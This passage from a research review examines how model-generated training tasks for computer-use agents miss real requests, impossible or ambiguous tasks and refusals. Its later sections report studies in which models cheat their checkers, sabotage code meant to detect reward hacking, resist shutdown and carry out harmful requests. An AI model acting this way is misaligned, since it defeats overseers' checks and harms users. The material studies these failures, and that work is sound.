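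AutoPlay explores one application at a time, which may also contribute. A model that has just seen the menus of a spreadsheet program is unlikely to propose a task like "Put this chart into my presentation." This can't be the whole explanation, because AutoPlay explored phone apps the same way and still produced some tasks that involve several apps.

Other systems avoid this gap, which shows that models can write tasks involving several applications if the procedure encourages them to. In AgentSynth, each short task leads to the next and can use whatever program suits it, and more than 60% of the longest tasks involve at least two programs. CUA-Gym requires at least 35% of its tasks to involve several applications, and 38% of its finished tasks do.

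AutoPlay's good match with AndroidWorld is less informative than it seems. AutoPlay explored the same 20 phone apps that AndroidWorld uses, so some similarity was likely. AndroidWorld's tasks are also all checked by programs, so there was the same reason to avoid vague requests as in AutoPlay. Comparing the two sets can't reveal a kind of request that both lack.

### Tasks the site doesn't support

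The choice of websites limits which tasks a model can write. Four of the ten replica sites that Fan and colleagues built for WebFactory are for travel: hotels, flights, car rental and short-term rentals. The other six are for shopping, food delivery, event tickets, jobs, email and company data. None covers banking, education, health care or government services, so agents trained on these sites don't practise tasks such as renewing a passport or making a doctor's appointment.

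Some sites are also harder to copy. Chae and colleagues report that their coding agent struggled with sites that deliver video or PDF documents, such as YouTube. They suggest using placeholder files. With these, an agent could practise finding and opening a video, but not answering questions about what happens in it.

The list of sites came from Mind2Web and its online version, both compiled by people. Of the 30 sites in the published examples, nearly all belong to American companies, including the pharmacy chain CVS, the used-car dealer CarMax and the truck rental company U-Haul. This slant toward American companies comes from the human-made list, not from the model that wrote the tasks.

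The actions in WebFactory's recordings give a less direct view of what its agent practised:

| Action | Share of recorded actions |
|---|---|
| Click | 47.8% |
| Wait | 24.1% |
| Scroll | 20.9% |
| Type | 5.3% |
| Press a key | 1.8% |
| Double-click | 0.2% |

Clicking, waiting and scrolling make up 92.8% of the actions, and typing makes up 5.3%. Typing looks rare partly because one typing action can enter a whole search term or even an email. In one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, the average attempt took 9.8 steps. At that length, there would be about one typing action in every two attempts, so few tasks can have involved forms with many text fields.

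The shares already add up to about 100% without counting dragging or final answers. Fan and colleagues present drag-and-drop interfaces as a feature of their sites, and every question needs a final answer, so the count may omit some actions.

These shares describe recordings made by OpenAI's computer-use-preview, and another agent might wait less or use the keyboard more on the same tasks. The high share of waiting in particular may be specific to computer-use-preview, since the sites run offline.

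### Tasks no program can check

Questions with short answers are the easiest tasks to check, and they seem to displace other kinds. In all 30 of VeriEnv's published examples, the agent has to report some information, such as a price, a rating or a number of search results. Only two also require it to change data the site stores: saving products at Best Buy, and creating an account and filling a cart at U-Haul. Chae and colleagues don't say how they chose the examples, so the full set of 7,400 tasks may be more balanced. But in their prompt for generating tasks, they ask for checkers that compare the answer with expected text or inspect something like the final page's address, and these are better suited to questions.

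AutoPlay's guidelines exclude vague requests such as "What is the weather like?" and instruct the model to name a city and a date instead. People do ask about the weather in these words, and a human assistant would assume they mean here and today. The guidelines also exclude "How do I view the weather forecast?" because answering it would take a demonstration in the app, not a piece of information. In CUA-Gym, the language models that vote on finished tasks can also replace an ambiguous instruction with a more precise one.

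*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) argues that single short answers are a poor match for the open-ended tasks people have in real life. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which the agent searches the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. One task is to prepare a presentation on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a title slide, five sections and a summary. Each section needs a reliable source, a picture on the right and a citation in the lower left.

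A program can't check such a presentation against one correct version, so Gill and colleagues divide the task into many small checks. Ordinary code can check whether the title is dark orange and whether the summary comes last. A language model judges whether a picture fits the topic. In a sample of 100 such checks, the verdicts agreed with an expert's 82% of the time. In a second sample, of only checks that use a model, they agreed 89% of the time.

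Their approach shows that open-ended tasks needn't be lost at this point, but each task took an estimated 9 to 18 hours of expert work. At nine hours each, 10,000 training tasks would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person. Gill and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code draft the checking programs, but people had to correct every draft because it contained mistakes or missed steps.

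Partial credit is also hard to award fairly. The strongest agent Gill and colleagues tested fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks, so training on such tasks would have to reward incomplete results. Yet they found that mistakes in the visual steps could make a result unusable even if the agent passed more than half of the other checks.

KNOWS wouldn't include the request for a quiet café either. Its instructions are meant to be clear enough for a careful person to follow without asking questions, so they are long and precise. The café request leaves the agent to work out what matters to the user.

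### Tasks too hard for the agent that demonstrates them

The largest measured loss occurs at the last point, when the teacher model attempts the tasks. AutoPlay generated about 20,000 phone tasks and 10,000 desktop tasks, but its GPT-4o-based teacher produced successful recordings for only about 8,000 and 3,500 of them. Roughly 60% of the phone tasks and 65% of the desktop tasks therefore contributed nothing to supervised fine-tuning. Some of these were impossible and rightly excluded, but Ramrakhya and colleagues don't report how many were possible but too hard for the teacher.

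The losses were also uneven. On phones, the teacher did badly at detailed text editing, complicated controls such as the spinning wheels for choosing a date, and moving between apps. The agent trained on its successful recordings then did badly on the same kinds of tasks in AndroidWorld. The missing recordings are a plausible cause, and Ramrakhya and colleagues expect a better teacher to help even if the tasks stay the same. But these skills may simply be hard for both models. Adding successful recordings of only these kinds of tasks and training the agent again could settle this.

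RL could still use tasks that the teacher failed, but Ramrakhya and colleagues trained only on the 8,000 phone tasks that the teacher solved, because this made training more stable.

Other systems also adjust to the teacher's abilities. When an agent fails a task in AgentSynth, Xie and colleagues list the task as too hard in the next prompt and request a simpler one. CUA-Gym drops a task if Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves it.

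The gap left by rejecting tasks that the agent failed can shrink as models improve. Developers who keep the rejected tasks can retry them with a stronger agent, and any task it completes was hard rather than impossible. A stronger agent doesn't help with requests that nobody wrote down or that no checker could grade.

### What designers leave out on purpose

Some omissions are deliberate, and only some of them are for safety:

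| What is missing | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | AgentSynth, AutoPlay's longer desktop tasks, WebFactory | Xie and colleagues cite safety and privacy; Fan and colleagues treat logins as a practical obstacle |
| CAPTCHAs | WebFactory | To isolate the agent's abilities |
| Payments and other transactions | AgentSynth | They would change something on a real website |
| Real personal information | AgentSynth | Privacy |
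| Emails and social media posts | AgentSynth | They would reach other people or change a real service |
| Taking photos, recording video, scanning documents | AutoPlay | None given |
| Delays, rate limits and rare server failures | CUA-Gym | The imitation apps don't reproduce them |

AgentSynth's restrictions make sense because its agents can use the live web. An unreliable agent with someone's password could lock the account, expose private data, or send an email that can't be taken back. Xie and colleagues also add pauses between actions so that their agents don't overload websites.

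Those reasons mostly don't apply on a replica site, where the accounts are invented and the emails don't reach real people. WebFactory's shop has a checkout with several steps, and its email program can write, reply and forward. Removing the login there is convenient because each attempt can start on the page where the task begins. But it also means the agent never has to deal with an expired session or a code sent to the user's phone.

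CAPTCHAs are different because there is a good safety reason not to train agents to solve them, even on a replica site. An agent that had practised solving them would be better at getting past a site's defenses. Fan and colleagues don't mention this reason. The agent could instead hand over to the user when it meets a CAPTCHA, and a replica site could include CAPTCHAs so that the agent can practise doing that.

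VeriEnv contradicts itself on logins. Chae and colleagues write that the Python library for their copied sites excludes payments, authentication and personal information. But in their prompt for building a site, they request a library that includes authentication, and in their prompt for writing tasks, they say to include the login process whenever a task requires it. They also define "hard" tasks, which number 1,528 or about a fifth of the total, as those that require authentication and substantial changes to the site. The published examples include signing in to the copies of Best Buy and LinkedIn, so agents evidently practise logging in, with accounts that exist only on the copies.

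Wang and colleagues list server failures among CUA-Gym's limitations, along with login procedures, slow networks and connections to outside services. Such failures are rare on any one page, but an agent that works for an hour may well encounter one. It then has to find out whether its last action took effect. For example, if the connection fails just after the agent submits a reservation for Cafe C, submitting it again could reserve a second table. Safety was not the reason for excluding server failures, and researchers could add failures like this to a replica site at no risk to anyone.

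### Is WebFactory's data "unbiased"?

Fan and colleagues say their method produces "diverse, executable, and unbiased task instructions", unlike human annotation, which they describe as having inherent biases. They don't define "unbiased", and tasks can only be unbiased relative to something they should represent.

A natural standard for judging generated tasks is the set of requests that people would actually make on such sites. By that standard, the tasks are biased if some kinds of request are much more or less common among them than among real requests. To test this, researchers could collect real requests involving shops, hotels and email programs, sort them and the generated tasks into the same categories, and compare each category's share of the two sets. They could also compare wording, such as how often an instruction leaves out a date or a price limit.

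None of the paper's experiments does this. The comparison of task generation methods measures how many tasks are executable, valid and complex, and how diverse they are. The diversity score rises from 0.31 without site knowledge or data to 0.84 with both, but Fan and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. Even a high score wouldn't show that the tasks are unbiased. A set of café tasks split equally among opening hours, menus, addresses and reservations would be varied, but if 80% of visitors wanted to know the opening hours, it would misrepresent what they ask.

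The procedure for "unbiased task construction" described in an appendix applies to the 90 tasks for testing agents on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking, not to the training tasks. As a sensible precaution against one kind of bias, Fan and colleagues wrote the test tasks before evaluating any agent, so they couldn't choose ones that their own agent happened to do well.

They also say that the test covers three stages of a customer's visit, beginning with ambiguous searches that require exploration. But all nine published examples give the agent precise instructions, such as a product name, a set of dates or a list of amenities. Even the test tasks therefore seem weighted toward requests with a clear result.

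The training tasks have at least one bias by design, so "unbiased" is the wrong word for them. WebFactory's answerability check excludes questions with several reasonable answers, however often people ask them. Fan and colleagues had good reason to adopt this rule, because it helps make the rewards reliable.

### Suspected gaps that nobody has measured

Model-written instructions may be too similar to each other. Wang and colleagues clearly expected this in CUA-Gym, because they use three rules against repetition:

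- A program flags an instruction if its meaning is too close to an existing one, with a similarity of at least 0.85 between numerical representations of the two.
- It rejects an instruction that shares more than half of its four-word sequences with an earlier one.
- Each sentence pattern, such as "Apply X formatting to column Y", may appear at most three times per application.

They don't report how many drafts broke these rules, which would have indicated how repetitive the model was. The rules also compare only tasks that exist, so they can stop a model from repeating a request but can't detect one it never writes. The websites that a coding agent invented for Weblica tended to look alike at first, which is some evidence of sameness in a related area.

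Language coverage is another likely gap. The papers on these five systems describe their tasks by application, subject, difficulty or length, but not by language or country. The Russian-language sites in WebPageBench show that researchers can build practice sites in other languages, but that benchmark is for testing agents, not training them. An agent trained mainly on American sites might have trouble with unfamiliar address forms or with dates that put the day before the month. Without a comparison, we don't know how large the effect is.

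The most useful missing measurement is a comparison of generated tasks with real use. AutoPlay's comparison used benchmarks. CUA-Gym used data about real use to choose its applications, but didn't compare its finished tasks with what people ask for. Researchers could collect 1,000 requests from consenting users and have people judge whether each closely matches a generated task. If 20% had no match, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Recording why each request is missing would also show which of the four points accounts for the most missing requests.

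### Starting from real work

Wang and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to fill the gaps. To decide which web applications to imitate for CUA-Gym, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their typical tasks. They also used data on software use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The 94 imitation applications cover O\*NET's major occupational groups, and they used the index to guide their choice within each group.

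For every application, a language model then draws up a tree of features from the documentation and web research. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points, such as number formats and text wrapping. CUA-Gym generates tasks in three passes:

1. The first pass covers the whole tree, so that no feature is left out.
2. The second looks for combinations with too few tasks. A combination consists of a platform, a subject area, a difficulty, a setting (commercial, educational, scientific or personal), and whether the task involves one application or several. The fewer tasks a combination has, the more often the program picks it.
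3. The third adds unusual cases, such as rare actions and odd combinations of applications.

This procedure should prevent a gap like AutoPlay's, because a program counts the tasks in each category and fills the empty ones. No subject category makes up more than 21% of the finished tasks. But the stated quotas can't all be true. Wang and colleagues say that each of the 110 applications gets at least 1,000 tasks. That would require 110,000 tasks if each counted toward one application, and CUA-Gym has only 32,112. To meet the quota, the average task would have to count toward more than three applications, but 62% of the tasks involve just one.

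Filling every category also makes the tasks less representative of actual work. If office workers wrote a hundred emails for every image they edited, the program would still push the two toward equal numbers. This may be better for training, since an agent needs practice at rare activities too. But a developer can't use a set with equal numbers of common and rare tasks to measure how well an agent will do in a typical office.

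A list of occupations and applications also gives little information about how people phrase requests. One example task for Calc is to put a thin black border around a certain range of cells, with dotted lines inside it. Another is to set the vertical alignment of a merged title cell to "middle". A feature list naturally leads to such tasks, but the person with the spreadsheet might just say "Make this table easier to read." That request has no unique answer, so it drops out at the same step as the quiet café example.

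Both sources have their own biases. O\*NET describes American jobs, so it is a poor guide to work elsewhere and doesn't cover private errands. The Anthropic Economic Index reflects people who already use Claude, and they presumably use it more for things it does well. Work that current models do badly may therefore be rare in the index, even if people would want to delegate it.

Tasks could also be based on real documents. CUA-Gym already bases tasks partly on prepared files, along with software documentation and research into how people use the software. A real budget or meeting schedule would have the inconsistencies and odd abbreviations that invented files tend to lack. But a finished document doesn't show what the person who made it would have asked an agent to do, so a model still has to guess the request. Real documents can also contain private information, and removing it may remove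 some of the untidiness that made them useful.

AgentSynth bases its tasks on imaginary people. In one example, the persona is a college student, and the task builds on a search for the date of the graduation ceremony. At the fourth difficulty level, the agent has to open a calendar and scroll back month by month from March 2025 to June 2024. In another example, a teenager wants to challenge a parent about investing in fossil fuels. In the last subtask, the agent makes a pivot table from two numbers, although pivot tables are meant for summarizing large amounts of data.

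Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of AgentSynth's tasks relevant to the persona, so such cases may be exceptions. But they suggest that a persona has more effect on what a task is about than on whether anyone would ask for it.

The most direct remedy would be to use real requests. A company that runs a browser agent for customers could sample their requests, remove personal details and recreate the tasks on replica sites. This would add subjects and wording missing from the generated tasks. But customers stop asking for things the product can't do, so the sample could leave out the tasks the agent most needs to practise. The company would also have an interest in presenting its customers' requests as typical of everyone's. Real requests also come without ground-truth answers. If a customer asked for somewhere quiet to work near the station, the developers would still have to discard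 the request, make it more precise or leave the grading to a judge.

### Human-written tasks have gaps too

People don't automatically write representative tasks either. In KNOWS, every task ends in Google Docs, Sheets or Slides. Gill and colleagues could use Google's template categories and language models for ideas, and they created some tasks by changing the subject of earlier ones, for example from the history of video games to gene editing. They also require each task to use at least five pieces of information from at least two websites, which rules out most of the quick requests people make on an ordinary day.

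Like generated task sets, KNOWS avoids things that are hard to check. Its agents search the live web, so it favors information that doesn't change over time and that several websites provide. The question "What are Cafe A's weekend hours?" is ideal for WebFactory, which controls the site and already has the answer, but a poor fit for KNOWS, because a real café can change its hours.

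## What does an agent inherit from the model that wrote its tasks?

A language model can shape an agent by writing its tasks, demonstrating them or judging its attempts. We can learn more from the available experiments about the effects of demonstrations than about those of task writing. Tasks influence the agent mainly through what they have in common. Nearly all of them are possible, clear and permitted, so the agent practises carrying out instructions but rarely has to stop because a task is impossible, ask because it is unclear or refuse because it is not permitted.

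### WebFactory's three generators

Fan and colleagues compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as generators for WebFactory. Each model wrote the code for the practice sites, wrote the tasks and carried them out to produce the recordings. The researchers then trained an agent on each model's data and tested the agents on public benchmarks for taking single steps and finding elements on a screen.

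The agent trained on GPT-5's data did best on most measures. The agent trained on Opus 4.1's data did almost as well, and the results for Sonnet 4's data varied more across benchmarks. The paper presents these results only in a chart, without numbers, and mentions no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the differences are.

Because each model built the sites, wrote the tasks and demonstrated them, we can't tell which job affected the trained agent's performance. Suppose GPT-5 wrote less useful tasks than Opus 4.1 but clicked more accurately. The agent trained on GPT-5's data could still score higher, because WebFactory's reward compares every action with the recorded one, and the benchmarks also grade single actions. To isolate the effect of task writing, Fan and colleagues would have to keep the sites and the demonstrating agent the same and vary only the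 model that writes the tasks.

They nevertheless conclude that a generator's reasoning and knowledge "directly cap the potential of the final agent". A ranking of three generators can't show a cap, because that would take evidence that the agents stop improving as their data grows, each at a level that depends on its generator.

OS-Helix includes a cleaner comparison, but between models that demonstrated the tasks, not models that wrote them. Yang and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the same 800 generated tasks, then trained the same model on each set of recordings. That model completed 46.5% of OSWorld tasks before training, 54.0% after training on Kimi's recordings and 58.8% after training on Claude's. The difference between Claude and Kimi is 17 of 361 tasks, which could be due to chance. Claude may also have solved more of the 800 tasks, which would have given the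 trained model more to learn from.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

*UI-Oceanus* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents trained on a stronger model's output hit a "distillation ceiling". It claims that they learn what the parts of a screen mean but not how the software behaves. For example, an agent may recognize a "submit" button but not predict that clicking it with a field still empty produces an error message.

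Their remedy is to learn from the software itself. A program clicked through the small apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and recorded 20.8 million actions in a month. They kept 3.4 million of these and trained models to predict a description of the next screen from the current screenshot and the action. Another language model wrote those descriptions based on the real next screen, not a guess at it.

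Extra training on predicting screens raised the share of correct steps from 54.9% to 58.5%, averaged over seven models. After the same further training, one model completed 66 of 149 live tasks with this extra training and 59 without it. These results suggest that predicting screens helps. They don't show that learning from a teacher's labels has a ceiling, because no model in the comparison received an equal amount of extra training on such labels. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of distillation for the claim that there is a ceiling.

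The argument is still reasonable for pure imitation, which trains a student to match its teacher, mistakes included. Filtering loosens this limit. If a teacher completes a task in half of its attempts and developers keep only the successes, a student that copied those recordings perfectly would complete the task every time. Filtering can't help with a task the teacher never completes, because there are no successful recordings to copy. RL can help if the agent sometimes completes the task by itself.

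The clearest case of a student outperforming its teacher involves a judge rather than an agent. Wang and colleagues trained the judge for VeriCUA first on Kimi-K2.6 traces that reached the right verdict, and then with RL on outcomes that a program had determined. Even the 1-billion-parameter version judged attempts better than Kimi-K2.6.

For agents, the evidence is less direct. After learning from recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts at the full set of tasks, OS-Helix completed 62.8% of OSWorld tasks, and RL with checking programs raised this to 66.4%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 70.9% to 76.4%, so it solved some tasks it had failed in all three attempts before RL. Yang and colleagues' main results don't include a score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they don't show whether OS-Helix outperformed it.

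RL depended heavily on the demonstrations. Without them, it raised the score only from 46.5% to 48.2%. The algorithm also mattered. A standard one lowered the trained agent's score to 60.5% because it gave long pieces of code more weight than short clicks, which made the agent drift toward writing code.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both teacher and student. Its 9-billion-parameter agent, SCOPE, learned first from Qwen3.7-Plus and then from RL on generated tasks. It scored 54.2% on OSWorld, compared with 73.3% for its teacher. An agent this small may reach the limit of its own capacity long before it matches its teacher.

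Agents can also improve without new demonstrations. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes RL on 6,000 AgentSynth tasks, which raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3% with the best judge and to 30.5% with the next best. The agent in this setup depends on a judge instead of a demonstrator. In an NVIDIA tutorial (2026), a program checked the results instead, and a model's successes on 20 held-out customer-support tasks rose from 10 to 17. Among other things, the model learned to set a request's priority to "Urgent" before saving. The improvement is useful, but the test was small and used the same workflow as the training.

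### Impossible tasks

Most pipelines try to remove impossible tasks. WebFactory would reject "What is Cafe B's phone number?" if no page displayed the number. Its agent therefore never trains on a question whose correct answer is that the site doesn't have the information. WebFactory's list of actions also doesn't include giving up or asking the user a question.

OS-Helix can end a task with the status "failure", but outcome rewards give it little reason to. If every training task is possible, stopping early earns nothing, so trying is never worse, however small the chance of earning a reward of 1.

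The best evidence that training only on answerable problems changes a model's behavior comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way with RL. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward. After training, the models were tested on three sets of unanswerable questions and declined to answer at most 16% of them, and often close to none.

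Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. After this training, the three larger models declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual ones unlike the training problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved much less. The training also lowered accuracy on one set of competition problems by 3 to 10 points.

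*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether computer-use agents stop when an instruction makes no sense. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as clicking a delete button to save a file. Others conflict with the screen, such as clicking the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the correct response is to end the task. This table gives the share of correct responses, and the arrows show the effect of telling the agent to check first whether the instruction is feasible.

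| Model | Ordinary instructions, no reminder | Contradicts itself | Conflicts with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.0% | 9.9% → 34.6% | 6.6% → 28.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.2% → 23.8% | 5.0% → 23.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 0.9% → 2.2% | 1.9% → 4.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% → 0.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

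The last three models specialize in operating interfaces, and they respond least to the reminder. Size doesn't explain this, because the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B is smaller than UI-TARS and UI-Venus and responds more than both. We would expect these weak responses if training on feasible tasks taught agents to act even when a task is impossible. But the models differ in many other ways, and Huang and colleagues didn't test one model before and after such training. Each test also covers only the next action on one phone screen, whereas a real agent could check other screens before concluding that a task is impossible.

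The paper's own remedy changes the model's internal activity while it runs. It compares this activity for matching pairs of feasible and infeasible instructions. When a new instruction resembles the infeasible ones, it adds a signal that pushes the model toward ending the task. Together with the reminder, this raised UI-Venus's score to 44.2% on self-contradictory instructions and 66.6% on those that conflict with the screen. Its score on ordinary instructions fell from 74.6% to 71.4%.

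Nobody seems to have tried mixing some impossible tasks into generated web tasks, as has been done in mathematics. Such tasks would be easy to make. For agents that call software tools, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) has several agents attempt a task, then removes the tools that every successful attempt used. On the café site, developers could similarly delete the page with Cafe A's hours and reward the agent for reporting that the hours are missing. They would have to check that the hours don't appear elsewhere, such as at the bottom of the home page. The tasks that WebFactory's validators reject as unanswerable are another source, and each already comes with the reason.

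### Ambiguous tasks

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks that called for caution. A third of the tasks were ambiguous, a third were contradictory or impossible, and in the rest a harmless instruction had a harmful result. In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In other tasks, agents made up email addresses or amounts of money to transfer.

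An LLM judge found that the models intended to go ahead anyway in 74% of the ambiguous tasks and 87% of the contradictory or impossible ones. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behavior, so the rates don't represent everyday use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Across all 90 tasks, the rate was 63% to 73% for the three models trained for computer use (two Claude models and OpenAI's computer-use-preview) and 84% to 96% for the others. This doesn't support the idea that computer-use training always makes agents more reckless, though the companies' other training may account for the difference. Computer-use-preview, which demonstrated WebFactory's tasks, still pressed on in 60% of the ambiguous tasks among the 90. WebFactory's own tasks are designed to be clear, so its recordings probably contain few such guesses, but they also contain few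 examples of what to do instead when a task is ambiguous.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, identify ambiguous instructions as one reason an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. They recommend letting agents clear up the ambiguity by interacting with the user. Fara-1.5's simulated user is one way to include such interaction in training.

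### Harmful requests

Training on harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to do harmful ones. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open models on ordinary web tasks and gave them harmful web requests before and after. The percentages they report correspond to 63 requests:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful requests completed | Harmful requests refused |
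|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 |

All three models completed more harmful requests, but only Llama refused fewer. The other two had hardly refused any to begin with, so they mostly got better at completing requests they would already have attempted. Hahm and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as consistent, but that is true only of their coding tests, where refusals fell in all five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

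Refusals nearly always start with the same few words. Forcing Llama to begin every response with "I can't" made it refuse all the harmful web requests, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. A language model then proposed 100 other openings. The one that best combined refusals with success on ordinary tasks raised refusals on the web by 68 points on average and lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than 2 points.

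Kang and colleagues put the refusals into the training data instead. Their ordinary tasks are generated and come with checking programs, which makes this the closest experiment to the systems in earlier sections. They measured safety with OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's instruction looks harmless but carrying it out in that situation causes harm:

| SCOPE's training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harms avoided |
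|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and 460 recordings of working around a hazard | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and 81 refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then RL on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks didn't make the agent less safe, but the agent wasn't very safe to begin with. Most of the improvement in safety came from just 81 human-selected refusals, and later RL on ordinary tasks barely weakened it. OS-BLIND counts an agent as avoiding harm even if it fails at the task, so the scores overstate how often the agent avoids harm through good judgment. More refusals weren't better, since the OSWorld score fell to 43.2% when Kang and colleagues replaced the hazard recordings with additional refusals.

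SCOPE's teacher, Qwen3.7-Plus, avoided only 5% of the harms. Its student did far better because developers added examples of behavior that the teacher rarely shows. OpenCUA, which learned from human demonstrations, has the same weakness as the teacher. It avoided 1.0% to 2.3% of the harms, depending on its size, compared with 2.3% to 6.0% for EvoCUA, which learned from generated tasks. Both kinds of training seem to leave out examples of refusing.

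### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

An agent that learns to exploit its checkers might also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with programming tasks. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, such as making a program exit with a success signal before any test runs. Then they trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's training where such tricks worked.

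Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then improved its answers in chat-style tests, but much of the misconduct remained in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

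In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues found a similar spread without RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and the model then gave some harmful advice and resisted being shut down. Their method is closer to that of systems that train agents to imitate every attempt a checker accepts, although those systems mix the wrongly accepted attempts with many honest ones.

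Generated web tasks differ from the tasks in both experiments. A model that makes a program exit before its tests run is plainly avoiding the work. A web agent that answers "9 am to 5 pm" for every café may only have learned a bad habit, since it can't see that the checker is lenient. The effect of permission in Anthropic's study suggests that misconduct spreads when a model treats its behavior as cheating, so accidental exploits are probably less dangerous. An agent that found the database its checker reads and edited the entry would be more like the models in those experiments. No published study seems to have tested whether reward hacking on computer-use tasks leads to wider misconduct.

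### Traits in data that looks clean

A teacher model can sometimes pass a trait to its student through data that has no visible connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed through filtered numbers. The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same model. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, later found that merely rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Many computer-use agents learn from a teacher in another model family, as when a Qwen model is trained on recordings of Claude, so hidden transfer seems unlikely for them. It is more plausible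 when developers train one copy of a model on recordings of another copy that was trained differently. No published study appears to have tested hidden transfer with computer-use tasks or recordings.
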